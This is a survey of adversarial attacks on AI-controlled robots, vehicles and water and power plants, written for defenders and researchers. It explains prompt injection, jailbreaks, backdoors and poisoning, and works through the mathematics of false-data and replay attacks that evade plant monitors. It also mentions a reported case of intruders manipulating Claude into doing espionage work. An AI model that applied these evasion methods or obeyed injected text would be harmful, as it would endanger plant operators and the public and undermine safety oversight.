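# Adversarial attacks on AI-controlled robots, vehicles and critical infrastructure

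## How AI-controlled machines work and where they can be attacked

An AI-controlled machine is a robot, vehicle or industrial plant in which a learned model helps decide what the machine does next. A learned model is software whose behaviour comes from training data rather than hand-written rules. Delivery robots, drones and self-driving taxis need such models to move. Waterworks and power stations depend on them less and use them mostly to forecast demand and watch for faults. An attack on these machines can cause a collision, a flood or unsafe drinking water, which an attack on an office network rarely does.

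Two research communities study the problem. One grew out of machine learning. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, date its beginnings to the mid-2000s, when researchers showed that slight changes to an email could get it past a spam filter. In 2014, others showed that changes a person may not notice in a picture can make image-recognition networks fail. The second community comes from industrial engineering and protects operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that run physical processes. The intrusions it deals with mostly involve stolen passwords and equipment left open to the internet, and rarely involve fooling a neural network. The central question of the subject is why attacks that work in the laboratory differ so much from attacks in the field, and part of the answer is where the AI sits inside the machine.

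### One command through a mobile robot

Suppose a hospital runs a fleet of wheeled delivery robots, and a nurse orders one to carry a tray of samples to the laboratory.

The order first goes to a cloud account, a web service that the hospital and often the manufacturer use to manage the whole fleet. The account holds the maps, job list, staff logins and software updates. It assigns the job to a free robot and sends the order over the wireless network.

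The robot's cameras supply images, its lidar measures distances by timing reflected laser light, and its wheel counters track how far it has rolled. Software merges these measurements into a single estimate of where the robot is and what is around it, a step engineers call sensor fusion. A perception model turns the images into a list of objects, such as a person two metres ahead who is walking left. All later steps, including route planning, use this list, so if the person is missing from it, the robot will plan its route as though the corridor were empty.

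The planner then picks a path and a speed. In older designs, it is a conventional program that searches a map. Newer robots may use a language model to break the order into steps. *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a model often writes its plan in a fixed, machine-readable format that a control module then executes. A vision-language-action model instead turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction directly into robot movements. This removes the boundary between perception and planning, where an engineer could conveniently have put a check.

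The controller translates a command such as "forward at 0.8 metres a second" into motor currents. It runs a control loop that measures the speed, compares it with the target and adjusts the motor many times a second. Controllers have traditionally used simple arithmetic, with no learning, but Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri report in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that neural networks now frequently supplement or replace the classic designs. Both kinds of controller carry out the plan they are given precisely, even if it is a bad one.

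A careful manufacturer puts a safety layer between the controller and the motors. This simple, separate mechanism limits or stops the machine whatever the AI commands. On a delivery robot, it could be a bumper or a laser scanner that cuts motor power when something comes too close. The safety layer covers only dangers that its designers could express as a distance, a speed or a force. It would not stop a robot from taking samples to the wrong ward or filming a patient's room, because the robot can do both without exceeding those limits.

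Lopez Pellicer and colleagues argue that a weakness in perception usually affects the rest of the system, because perception feeds planning and control with little or no human oversight, and because sensor fusion and path planning can amplify the mistake. They infer this from the architecture, which also damps errors. A person whom the model misses in one video frame may reappear in the next, the lidar may report an obstacle that the camera model overlooked, and the safety layer may stop the robot in time. Of the 237 papers that Lopez Pellicer and colleagues included, only 79 concern autonomous systems, while the other 158 concern computer vision in general. Tekeste and colleagues distinguish the robustness of a model from the safety of the whole system. A system can stay safe even if a model inside it is fragile, and a system with a very robust model can still be unsafe if the password to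 its cloud account is weak.

### The same path through a water plant

Suppose an operator at a water treatment works wants to keep the water in the clean-water tank three metres deep. Engineers describe plants like this with the Purdue Model, which divides their systems into numbered levels. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from nine agencies in seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), uses a version that runs from Level 0 (sensors, pumps and valves) to Levels 4 and 5 (business networks).

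The operator types the number into a screen at Level 2. Supervisory software, usually called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), passes it down to a programmable logic controller (PLC) at Level 1. A PLC is a small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves and motors. It repeatedly reads the level sensor, runs its program and sets the pump. Readings travel back along the same path to the operator's screen and on to a historian, a database at Level 3 that stores the plant's past measurements.

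The arithmetic of the loop shows why attackers care about sensors. Call the target *r*, the true level *x* and the sensor's reading *y*. The PLC acts on the error

*e* = *r* − *y*

and most industrial controllers keep correcting until *e* reaches zero. With an honest sensor, *y* = *x*, so the tank settles at *x* = *r*. If an attacker adds an offset *a* to the reading, then *y* = *x* + *a*, and the loop settles at

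*x* = *r* − *a*.

If the sensor reads half a metre low (*a* = −0.5), the tank fills to 3.5 metres while the operator's screen shows a steady 3.0. The PLC's program is unchanged, and the controller is working correctly. Working out how large an offset an attacker could add before monitoring software raised an alarm is a separate mathematical problem.

Many plants also have an independent safety system, with its own sensors and logic, that can shut equipment down. For the tank, this might be a float switch that cuts the pump at 3.8 metres. If the switch really is separate, it prevents an overflow even when an attacker controls every computer above it in the control hierarchy, but it does not act at lower levels, such as 3.5 metres.

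A plant differs from a robot in two ways. First, water levels and chemical concentrations often change over minutes or hours, so people have time to notice a problem and step in, but they see the process mainly through screens that an attacker may also control. Second, most of a plant's AI is outside the control loop, whereas a robot's AI is inside it, between sensor and motor.

### How much AI there is in plants

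According to CISA, most of the AI in Levels 0 to 3 consists of predictive models, which forecast values or flag anomalies, while large language models are used mostly at the business levels, often on data exported from the plant. At Level 3, predictive models use the historian's archive to forecast which machines will need maintenance, and some give operators recommendations. At Level 2, they check for early signs of faulty equipment. Direct control is the least common use, but some modern PLCs run small pre-trained models for tasks such as balancing loads, spotting anomalies locally or keeping equipment in a known safe state.

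Putting percentages on these uses is harder than it should be. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) gives the most detailed figures, from a survey by Takepoint Research that Nozomi and another seller of industrial security helped pay for. It asked about AI for cybersecurity:

| Use of AI in OT cybersecurity, 2026 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
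| Threat detection and alerting | 33.8% |
| Network monitoring and anomaly detection | 31.5% |
| Support for security analysts | 24.5% |
| Incident response and triage | 22.2% |
| Agentic AI (software that acts on its own), pilot or proof of concept | 16.2% |
| Agentic AI, in production | 5.0% |

We can't tell much from these numbers about how many plants let a model forecast demand or set a valve. For water, WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater*, a 2026 benchmark that draws on more than a hundred people in the industry, reports that just 2% of utilities use AI at scale. Alexander and Edwards (2026), in *Water utilities aren’t just adopting AI. They’re setting the standard*, are more optimistic and count 107 utility-led AI projects across five world regions in 2025. A hundred or so projects, many of them in customer service or at the pilot stage, are compatible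 with only 2% of utilities using AI at scale. Alexander works for Xylem, which sells water technology, so the article's optimism needs some discounting.

The Hampton Roads Sanitation District in Virginia, with 14 wastewater plants, has piloted generative AI to optimise power use and chemical dosing. Alexander states the principle that AI recommends and humans always decide. However, dosing is one of the quantities an attacker would most like to change. An operator who has accepted two hundred good recommendations in a row may not check the next one carefully, so the AI could end up controlling the dosing without anyone having decided that it should. CISA and its partners list this kind of dependence among the risks of AI in plants, along with the loss of manual skills.

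The agencies say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, that plants should limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and that any process that uses AI should be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual operation. But in an S&P Global survey, energy respondents put more emphasis than other industries on uses of AI that need little or no human intervention. That finding covers the companies' AI work in general, so it may reflect billing and trading more than turbine control.

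Only 11.9% of respondents to a Nozomi Networks survey had formally mapped which AI-driven decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety systems or continuity of operation. The other 88% would struggle to say where on their own site an attack on AI could do serious harm.

### Where each attack comes in

*Sensor spoofing* targets the first stage, sensing. The attacker feeds a sensor a false physical signal, such as light or radio, so that it reads incorrectly. For example, a false satellite signal shifts a drone's estimate of its position. In a plant, the attacker might interfere with the level probe or alter its reading on the way to the PLC. Altering the reading has the same effect on the tank but counts as ordinary network intrusion.

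An *adversarial example* is an input altered on purpose so that a learned model gets it wrong, even though the sensor works properly. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern or object that has this effect when a camera sees it. The camera records the patch accurately, but the perception model labels it wrongly. Published classifications blur the distinction between fooling the model and fooling the sensor. Xing and colleagues classify adversarial attacks as "digital" and spoofing as "physical", which leaves no clear category for printed patches. An entry in the MITRE ATLAS catalogue, which the threat-sharing project MISP reproduces, groups patterns on stickers and T-shirts with laser pointers and light bulbs. It is more useful for a defender to ask which component gave the false output. For example, a second camera of the same type doesn't help against a patch, because both cameras will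 record it accurately.

Industrial plants are also exposed to evasion attacks, in which hostile data passes for normal operation. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe these attacks in *Cybersecurity Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Control Systems*, a review of 101 studies. The attacks usually target anomaly detectors, software that raises an alarm when readings depart from normal behaviour. Fooling a detector does not disturb the plant's process, so the attack is useful only to someone who already has another way to do that.

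*Prompt injection* and *jailbreaks* both use words to attack language models and vision-language-action models. Prompt injection is text placed where a language model will read it and treat it as an instruction, such as a notice on a corridor wall or a line in a maintenance log that an assistant later summarises for the operator. The attacker doesn't need permission to command the machine. A jailbreak is a request worded to make a model do what it was trained to refuse, and it normally comes from somebody who can already talk to the robot. Xing and colleagues point out that jailbreaks designed for chatbots may not fully carry over to robots, because the robot's model must produce a plan that the control module can execute. This complicates the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker reached the stated goal, because a team that counts forbidden sentences will report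 a different rate for the same robot than a team that counts completed movements.

A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour put into a model during training and set off later by a chosen trigger. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call backdoor attacks the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later input, though they add that control of the source code can also work. Suppliers are much better placed than outsiders to get access at both stages. Poisoning is a cruder, related attack in which the attacker contaminates the training data so that the model learns wrong patterns. CISA recommends that plants keep retraining their models on their own readings to maintain accuracy, but anyone able to falsify those readings for months can also shape what the model treats as normal.

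In an extraction attack, the attacker builds a copy of a model by querying it repeatedly. This does no direct harm to the machine, but the attacker can then use the copy to prepare one of the other attacks without time pressure.

The remaining route is *ordinary software compromise*, through a stolen login, an unpatched server, or a PLC that accepts commands from anyone on the internet. An attacker can get in at any point with a network connection and needs no knowledge of AI. The attacker's commands carry the same authority as the operator's. A compromised cloud account also gives the attacker access to the entire fleet at once, whereas an adversarial patch affects only the robots that pass it.

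Adversarial examples, prompt injection, jailbreaks, backdoors and poisoning are attacks on the AI. Sensor spoofing and ordinary compromise are attacks on the machine around it, even when a learned model passes the error along. An attacker may also use AI as a tool against a target that contains none. Kim and colleagues describe a case Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which intruders manipulated its model Claude into carrying out most of the tactical work of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. An attacker could overfill the tank at the water works by corrupting the forecast that an advisory model gives the operator, by changing the target level through a stolen remote login, or by having a language model find that login and use it. Headlines would call all three "AI attacks on water", but the second involves no AI, and the defences have little in common.

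### Threat models for four attackers

A threat model describes an attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. For machines in public view, it should also state how likely someone is to notice the attack. Without a threat model, the claim that "researchers hacked a robot" means little, because it omits what knowledge, access and resources the researchers started with.

Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' goals into breaking availability (the system stops serving its users), violating integrity (it does the wrong thing) and compromising privacy (it leaks information). For the hospital robot, examples are a blocked corridor, a misdelivered sample and a stolen floor plan.

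Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker has full access to the model's internals, a black-box attacker has access only to its inputs and outputs, and grey-box attackers fall in between. Vassilev and colleagues write that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions and serve mainly to test systems against the worst case; they consider black-box attacks the most practical. An attack built on one model sometimes works on another, so an attacker can develop it on a similar public model and then try it on a closed product.

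*Access.* The same publication lists six capabilities an attacker may have: control of the training data, its labels, the model, the source code or the inputs at the time of use, and the ability to send queries. This list suits software, but for a machine it must also include physical or contractual access, such as standing in the same corridor, opening the cabinet or holding a maintenance contract.

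Machine-learning papers usually measure the resources an attack needs in queries and computing time. In the field, an attacker also has to pay for equipment, travel and, if the target is an industrial plant, the engineering knowledge to predict what the process will do. That knowledge can cost far more than everything else.

In laboratory papers, an attack usually counts as hard to notice if a person looking at the altered picture would not spot the change. An attacker in the field has to worry about alarms, security cameras and operators who might notice that a pump sounds different.

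The table fills in the fields for four typical attackers. The entries are judgements about the type, and any particular attacker may differ.

| | Passer-by | Supplier | Remote criminal | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Mischief, protest, stopping or diverting one machine | Hidden access, sabotage, data; or a dishonest employee's private aim | Money, usually by halting operations | Espionage; the option to disrupt in a crisis |
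| Knowledge | Black-box: what anyone can see or read | White-box for its own component, little about the rest | Common office and remote-access software, little about the process | Potentially everything, including plant drawings and copies of the equipment |
| Access | Line of sight, or text the machine will read | Training data, model files, updates, maintenance links | Stolen logins, exposed equipment | Networks, suppliers, insiders, physical approach |
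| Cost | Very low | Low in money, ruinous to the business if found | Moderate, spread over many victims | High, and affordable |
| Chance of being noticed | High: the attacker is on the spot | Low until the trigger comes | Low at first, then certain, because a ransom demand announces itself | Low by design |

The table's columns make the mismatch between laboratory and field less surprising. A remote criminal has no use for an adversarial patch, because halting a plant's computers is enough to demand money and the criminal already knows how to do that. The SANS Institute's 2025 survey, as summarised in *Number of ICS/OT Cyber Incidents Raises Alarms*, found that 21.5% of organisations had suffered an incident affecting their industrial systems in the past year and that 37.9% of the incidents originated from ransomware. If each affected organisation had one incident, roughly one in twelve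 of all those surveyed had a ransomware incident. The security firm Dragos's 2026 report, as covered in CIO Influence's *Dragos OT Cybersecurity Report*, found 49% growth in ransomware groups with reach into OT. Both sets of figures reach the public through companies that sell protection, which is a reason to treat the growth rate with some care but not to doubt the main pattern.

The same Dragos report, however, describes state adversaries who map control loops across industrial infrastructure, which means they are collecting the *r*, *x* and *y* of real plants. AI projects can help them even if nobody attacks the AI. CISA and its partners warn that gathering operational data in one place to train models gives an intruder information for a more targeted attack on the physical process. A water company could therefore make itself easier to attack by building a database to train a forecasting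 model, even if the model itself is secure.

Adversarial patches and prompt injection make the most sense for the passer-by, who is also the attacker with the least to gain from them. The supplier is the hardest of the four attackers to assess. Few outsiders can inspect a model for a backdoor, and some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. CISA advises buyers to demand a list of the software components, including how the AI is embedded, and the ability to turn off AI features.

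A completed threat model describes what sort of attack to expect from whom. Estimating how likely the attack is and how much it would harm the victim takes a separate step, called risk scoring.

### The public catalogues

Several public catalogues list known attacks, so that defenders in different organisations can use the same names. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues comes from NIST, the US standards institute, and covers what can go wrong with a learned model, from training to use. It defines terms such as "clean-label poisoning". It deliberately leaves out attacks on AI systems that resemble traditional cyberattacks, such as those using a stolen cloud password, because other taxonomies cover them.

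MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains two more. ATLAS catalogues tactics (what the attacker is trying to achieve at each stage) and techniques (how they do it) against systems that use AI. It is growing fast. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies in September 2025, and Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* puts the total two months later at 16 tactics and 84 techniques. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) credits one industry partnership with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, and reports that MITRE now publishes updates monthly. Much of the recent expansion concerns language models and software agents, and robots have not yet received the same attention. The partnership's first scenarios for rehearsing attacks,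 for example, featured chatbots inside companies.

MITRE's ATT&CK for ICS covers industrial control systems. WaterISAC's *MITRE Releases ATT&CK for ICS as Common Lexicon*, a notice from the water sector's security-sharing body, explains that it starts from goals specific to industry, such as disrupting a process, destroying property or harming people. Most of its 12 tactics, such as initial access, discovery and lateral movement, would be familiar to anyone who defends an office network. The two exceptions are "Inhibit Response Function" and "Impair Process Control". "Inhibit Response Function" means preventing alarms, operators and safety systems from responding, as jamming the float switch in the water works' tank would do. "Impair Process Control" means interfering with the control loop, as happened when that tank was overfilled.

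MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 78 techniques, 26 sub-techniques, 14 attacker groups and 10 campaigns in the industrial catalogue as of October 2026, with new entries for attacks on US water utilities. The catalogue for office and cloud networks lists 178 groups and 57 campaigns. Industrial attacks are rarer, harder to detect, or both, but the counts alone don't show which.

ATT&CK and ATLAS also accept different kinds of evidence. MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as "grounded in real-world observations". ATLAS accepts laboratory results as well, and since September 2025 has graded each technique by maturity. "Feasible" means that it has worked in research, "demonstrated" that it has worked in an exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" that an attacker has used it in a real incident. Without these grades, a technique count can mislead as a measure of danger, because it gives a method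 that worked once in a university the same weight as one that criminals use every week.

An analyst who traces an attack through the hospital robot will need NIST or ATLAS for the fooled perception model, ATT&CK's office and cloud catalogue for the fleet account, and perhaps ATT&CK for ICS for the effects on the motors. CISA advises plants to use ATLAS alongside ATT&CK when they model threats.

### What each kind of evidence can show

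ATLAS's three grades are a good start, but they group together kinds of evidence with different weaknesses. For instance, a test bed, which is a small working plant built for experiments, has the real water and pumps that a simulation lacks, but it has no operators working overnight.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Whether an attack or defence is possible under stated assumptions, and how large its effect can be | Whether a real machine meets the assumptions |
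| Laboratory experiments | That an attack works on a given model or robot, and how often | That it works outdoors, on other models, or for someone with less access |
| Tests on products | That equipment people can buy has a flaw | Whether anyone has exploited it, or how common it is in products nobody tested |
| Industrial test beds | How a physical process responds to an attack | How a full-size plant, with its staff and safety systems, would cope |
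| Incident records | What attackers have done, and with what result | Attacks that nobody noticed or reported, and attacks nobody has tried yet |
| Tests of AI models as attackers | What a particular model could do with particular tools on the test date | What newer models can do, or how a defended site would hold up |
| Tests of defences | How well a defence stops the attacks the testers chose | How it fares against an attacker who has studied it |

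## When a false reading can go unnoticed

At the water works, a level sensor that reads half a metre low makes the tank settle half a metre too high. Whether the operator finds out depends on what the monitoring software can compare the reading with. The software can't tell from a single reading of 3.0 metres that the sensor is wrong, because an accurate sensor would give the same reading if the water were three metres deep. It needs either related measurements from other sensors, or earlier readings and a model of how the tank fills. Some false signals pass both kinds of comparison, and mathematical analysis can identify which ones.

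### The standard model and its alarm

Control engineers describe a process by its state *x*, a list of the numbers that matter, such as tank levels, pressures or voltage angles. The standard model has two lines:

*x*(*t*+1) = *Ax*(*t*) + *Bu*(*t*) + *w*(*t*)

*y*(*t*) = *Hx*(*t*) + *e*(*t*) + *a*(*t*)

The upper line gives the next state, which depends on the present state, the commands *u* (such as pump speeds) and random disturbances *w*. The lower line gives the sensor readings *y*, which combine the state variables with measurement noise *e*. The matrices *A*, *B* and *H* are tables of fixed numbers that describe the plant. The attacker adds *a*, which is zero for every sensor the attacker cannot reach.

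The monitor cannot measure *x* directly, so it calculates an estimate, *x̂*. It then calculates the residual, *y* − *Hx̂*, which is the gap between the actual sensor readings and those expected if the estimate were right. An alarm goes off when the length of the residual, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, exceeds a threshold *τ*. A snapshot check takes *x̂* to be the state that best fits the current readings. A check over time usually relies on a Kalman filter, an algorithm that predicts each reading from the earlier ones and then corrects its estimate. *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems* (Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues) describes a common version that adds up the squared residuals, scaled by their normal spread, over a window of recent readings.

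Noise keeps the residual above zero even when there is no attack, so the threshold is a compromise between false alarms and missed attacks. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the software checks once a minute, operators get about 14 false alarms a day. They will probably ask for a higher threshold, which lets an attacker falsify readings by a larger amount without setting off an alarm.

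### False data that fits the equations

The residual measures whether the readings are consistent with each other and with the model, but false readings can also be consistent. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) shows how to construct such readings for a power grid. Grid control centres estimate the state of the network from many meters, often with a simplified linear model.

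Suppose the attacker knows *H* and wants to shift the estimate by some error *c*. The attacker adds *a* = *Hc* to the readings. With equally accurate meters, the best-fitting estimate is

*x̂* = (*H*ᵀ*H*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*y*

and adding *Hc* to *y* moves it to *x̂* + *c*, because (*H*ᵀ*H*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*Hc* = *c*. The new residual is

(*y* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *y* − *Hx̂*

which is the old residual. If the original readings passed the check, the false ones pass too, however large *c* is. They are the readings that the meters would have given if the grid really had been in the state *x* + *c*.

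In a numerical example, three noise-free meters measure *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₁ − *x*₂, and the true state is (1.0, 0.4).

| Change to the meters | Readings | Estimate | Length of residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1.0, 0.4, 0.6) | (1.0, 0.4) | 0 |
| Add 0.2 to meters 1 and 3 | (1.2, 0.4, 0.8) | (1.2, 0.4) | 0 |
| Add 0.2 to meter 1 only | (1.2, 0.4, 0.6) | (1.133, 0.467) | 0.115 |

Here the length of the residual is |*y*₁ − *y*₂ − *y*₃| / √3, so the alarm only tests whether the third meter's reading equals the first minus the second. An attacker who controls any two of the three meters can change the estimate while keeping that equation true.

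Suppose the grid company protects meters 1 and 2. A hidden attack must have the form *Hc* = (*c*₁, *c*₂, *c*₁ − *c*₂). The attacker can't change the first two readings, so *c*₁ and *c*₂ must be zero. The third entry is then zero as well, and no hidden attack remains. The same argument shows that hidden attacks on any linear system are impossible exactly when the protected meters alone would be enough to determine the state. An attacker can still introduce errors small enough to fall within the noise allowance. With a threshold of 0.05, an attacker could push meter 3 off by up to 0.087 and shift each of the two estimates by about 0.03.

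In the longer journal version of the paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) proved that a hidden attack always exists if the attacker can reach more than *m* − *n* meters, where *m* is the number of meters and *n* the number of state variables. Far fewer meters are often enough. In their simulation of a standard 300-node test grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker needed access to only 10 meters in most cases to put a chosen error into one state variable.

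### Replayed readings and added noise

An attacker who doesn't know *H* can use the plant's own readings. In a replay attack, the attacker records the sensors while the plant runs normally, then plays the recording back to the monitor while sending harmful commands to the pumps. The recorded readings are consistent with one another because the plant really produced them. The Stuxnet malware used part of this method. Weerakkody and colleagues assume that the attacker can read and overwrite every sensor. They give a condition on the controller and the filter under which the mismatch at the start of the recording fades, after which the alarm goes off no more often than in normal operation.

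In 2009, Mo and Sinopoli proposed a countermeasure now usually called watermarking. The controller adds a small, secret random signal to its commands, and live sensor readings show that signal's recent effects. If an attacker replays recorded readings, they show the effects of an older signal instead, so the residual grows.

The nudges also make the plant run less well. Weerakkody and colleagues simulated four connected tanks with two pumps and two level sensors, and averaged the results of 1,000 runs. In one test, they set the false-alarm rate at 5% and accepted a 30% rise in control cost, a score that penalises missed targets and pumping effort. The watermark then exposed the replay, which the ordinary alarm had missed. Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli (2014), in *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems*, likewise describe trading control performance for detection. A plant would have to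 accept this loss of performance every day to guard against an attack that may never come, which makes watermarking hard to sell to a plant manager.

*Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber Physical Attacks* shows that the scheme also misses attackers who eavesdrop on the plant and work out its model, though it detects those who only eavesdrop. Weerakkody and colleagues acknowledge this weakness for false data of the *Hc* kind. They suggest attaching extra components whose behaviour keeps changing in a pattern that only the defender knows. In their simulation, an attacker who knew the pattern's statistics but not the pattern itself was easy to detect, while one who knew everything stayed hidden.

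### What no monitor can detect

In *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012) studied what the best possible monitor could achieve. They call an attack undetectable if the plant, starting from some other state, would produce the same readings without any attack.

The water tank fits this definition fairly well. Suppose meters record the flow in and out, so the monitor can calculate how much the level should change between readings. A sensor that always reads half a metre low still shows the right changes. An accurate sensor would give the same readings if the tank had started with half a metre less water, so no analysis of the readings can distinguish the two cases. The readings conflict with the measured flow only while the offset is being introduced. An attacker could introduce it over 500 readings, one millimetre at a time, and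 noise may then hide the change. A longer alarm window would force the attacker to go more slowly, and a second, independent level sensor would expose the offset.

Pasqualetti and colleagues compared three types of monitor:

- A static monitor looks at each snapshot separately. It cannot detect any attack that acts on the process alone, such as opening a valve, because the sensors truthfully report the result.
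- A dynamic monitor knows the physics and follows the readings over time. To fool it, the attacker's signal must satisfy the equations at every instant, which is much harder.
- An active monitor also injects a secret signal, as watermarking does. In the worst case, it does no better than a dynamic monitor.

The result about active monitors holds because the system is linear, so its responses to the attack and to the secret signal add up. An attack that leaves no trace on its own therefore leaves none when the secret signal is present, and the attacker doesn't need to know the signal. Replay is easier to catch because it overwrites the response to the secret signal. Pasqualetti and colleagues therefore conclude that replay is not the worst case.

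Their attacker has full knowledge of the equations, knows the state at all times, and has unlimited computing power. Assuming such an attacker, they designed hidden attacks that stole water from a reservoir in a simulated network and destabilised a small simulated power grid. *False data injection attacks in control systems* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2010) studies a less powerful attacker, who wants to destabilise a process with a Kalman filter but controls only some of its sensors.

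### Recovering the true state

An alarm alerts the operator to a problem, but the pumps still need a usable reading. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out when software can recover the true state even though some readings are false. They assume that the attacker can make *q* of the *p* sensors report any values, and that the set of corrupted sensors stays the same.

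If two possible states would give different readings on only 2*q* sensors, an attacker whose real state is one of them can falsify *q* of those sensors to match the other. Either state then explains the data with *q* false sensors, so no calculation can tell which is real. Recovering the real state therefore requires any two states to give different readings on more than 2*q* sensors. Since there are only *p* sensors, 2*q* must be less than *p*, so recovery is possible only if fewer than half the sensors are corrupt.

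The three-meter case falls short even of that limit. When the attacker adds 0.2 to meter 1, the readings are (1.2, 0.4, 0.6). If meter 1 is false, the state is (1.0, 0.4). If meter 2 is false, it is (1.2, 0.6), and if meter 3 is false, it is (1.2, 0.4). Each of these states fits the other two readings, so the monitor can detect that one meter is false but can't correct it.

Following the process over time usually helps, because states that look alike on most sensors at one moment may differ a moment later. Fawzi and colleagues proved that for almost all linear systems, the number of false sensors that can be corrected reaches the largest whole number below *p*/2 within *n* time steps, where *n* is the number of state variables. That is one sensor out of three, or two out of five. Finding the smallest set of false sensors that explains the data is computationally hard in general, so they also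 offer a faster method that may correct fewer. A plant that sends all its readings through one server should not count its sensors as independent, because one break-in there corrupts them all.

### Why tiny changes add up in an image

A camera delivers far more numbers than a set of meters, and a perception model has no equation like *y*₁ − *y*₂ = *y*₃ to test them against. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the resulting weakness with a linear model, which multiplies each of the *n* numbers in an image by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker may change each number by at most *ε*. The attacker raises the numbers with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights, so every change pushes the total the same way. If the average size of a weight is *m*, the total moves by

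*ε* × *m* × *n*.

The change to each number is tiny, but the combined effect grows with the size of the image. A colour image 224 pixels square contains 150,528 numbers. If the model multiplies each number by a weight of size 0.01 and adds the results, an attacker who shifts every number by one brightness step in 255, always in the direction that raises the total, raises it by about 5.9. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically move the total by about 0.015. A model can therefore work well with a noisy camera and still fail against an attacker.

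Goodfellow and colleagues tested a simple linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. When they changed pixels by up to a quarter of the brightness range, which left the digits readable to people, the error rate rose to 99%. They argued that deep networks fail for the same reason, because designers make them behave almost linearly to make training easier.

That second step is weaker. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how networks behave between a normal image and its altered version, and found more bends in the attack direction than in random directions. The sum above is exact for a linear model and gives a quick attack that works on many deep networks, but it does not fully explain why those networks fail.

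### A guarantee for small changes

Randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee for deep networks too. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take any classifier, show it many copies of an image with random noise added, and return the most frequent answer. Let *σ* be the strength of the noise and *p* the probability of the most frequent answer, with *p* above one half. The answer then cannot change as long as the total change to the image is smaller than

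*R* = *σ* Φ⁻¹(*p*)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. The total change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

The proof uses the worst case, which is the classifier whose support for the original answer falls fastest as the image changes. That classifier is linear, and a total change of size *d* lowers its support from *p* to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/*σ*), which stays above one half until *d* reaches *R*.

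For *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. An attacker could shift one colour value by 163 of 255 brightness steps, or a hundred values by 16 steps each, without changing the answer. But the earlier attack shifted all 150,528 values by one step each, which gives a total size of 1.52, so the guarantee does not cover it.

Certified protection also lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of images at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3.0. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 67% at the smaller radius to 44% at the larger one, because a larger radius needs stronger noise. Software has to estimate *p* by sampling, so the guarantee holds only with high probability, and a robot would have to run its model many times on each video frame.

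An object placed in the scene can change the image by far more than the radius. A sticker that fills a square 50 pixels wide, about 5% of the image, and changes each colour value there by 100 steps would make a total change of about 34, more than fifty times the radius. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that standard smoothing certifies only round regions, and that researchers have been extending the method to other shapes. To cover a sticker, a shape would have to include its appearance from every angle and distance, and in every kind of light, in which the camera might see it.

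Smoothing guarantees only that the answer stays the same under small changes to the image the camera took. If the sticker is already on the wall, that image includes it, and smoothing can certify a wrong answer.

### How realistic the assumptions are

**A known process model.** Liu and colleagues' attacker needs the current layout of the grid, which changes with maintenance and breakdowns and is normally available only in control centres. An attack based on an outdated layout can fail. In the three-meter case, suppose that one of two parallel lines is out of service, so that meter 3 now reads half of *x*₁ − *x*₂. An attacker who doesn't know this still adds (0.2, 0, 0.2). The residual rises by 0.082, the same as if only meter 1 had been changed, so changing meter 3 as well doesn't make the attack any harder to detect.

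Wang, Ko and colleagues (2023) left white-box attacks out of their survey, *Evasion Attack and Defense on Machine Learning Models in Cyber-Physical Systems*, because they considered them less realistic in working plants. That is a reasonable assumption about most criminals but a poor one about the state groups that Dragos reports are mapping control loops. Erba and Tippenhauer (2020) found in *No Need to Know Physics* that attackers may not need a model of the process to evade detectors that learn normal behaviour from data.

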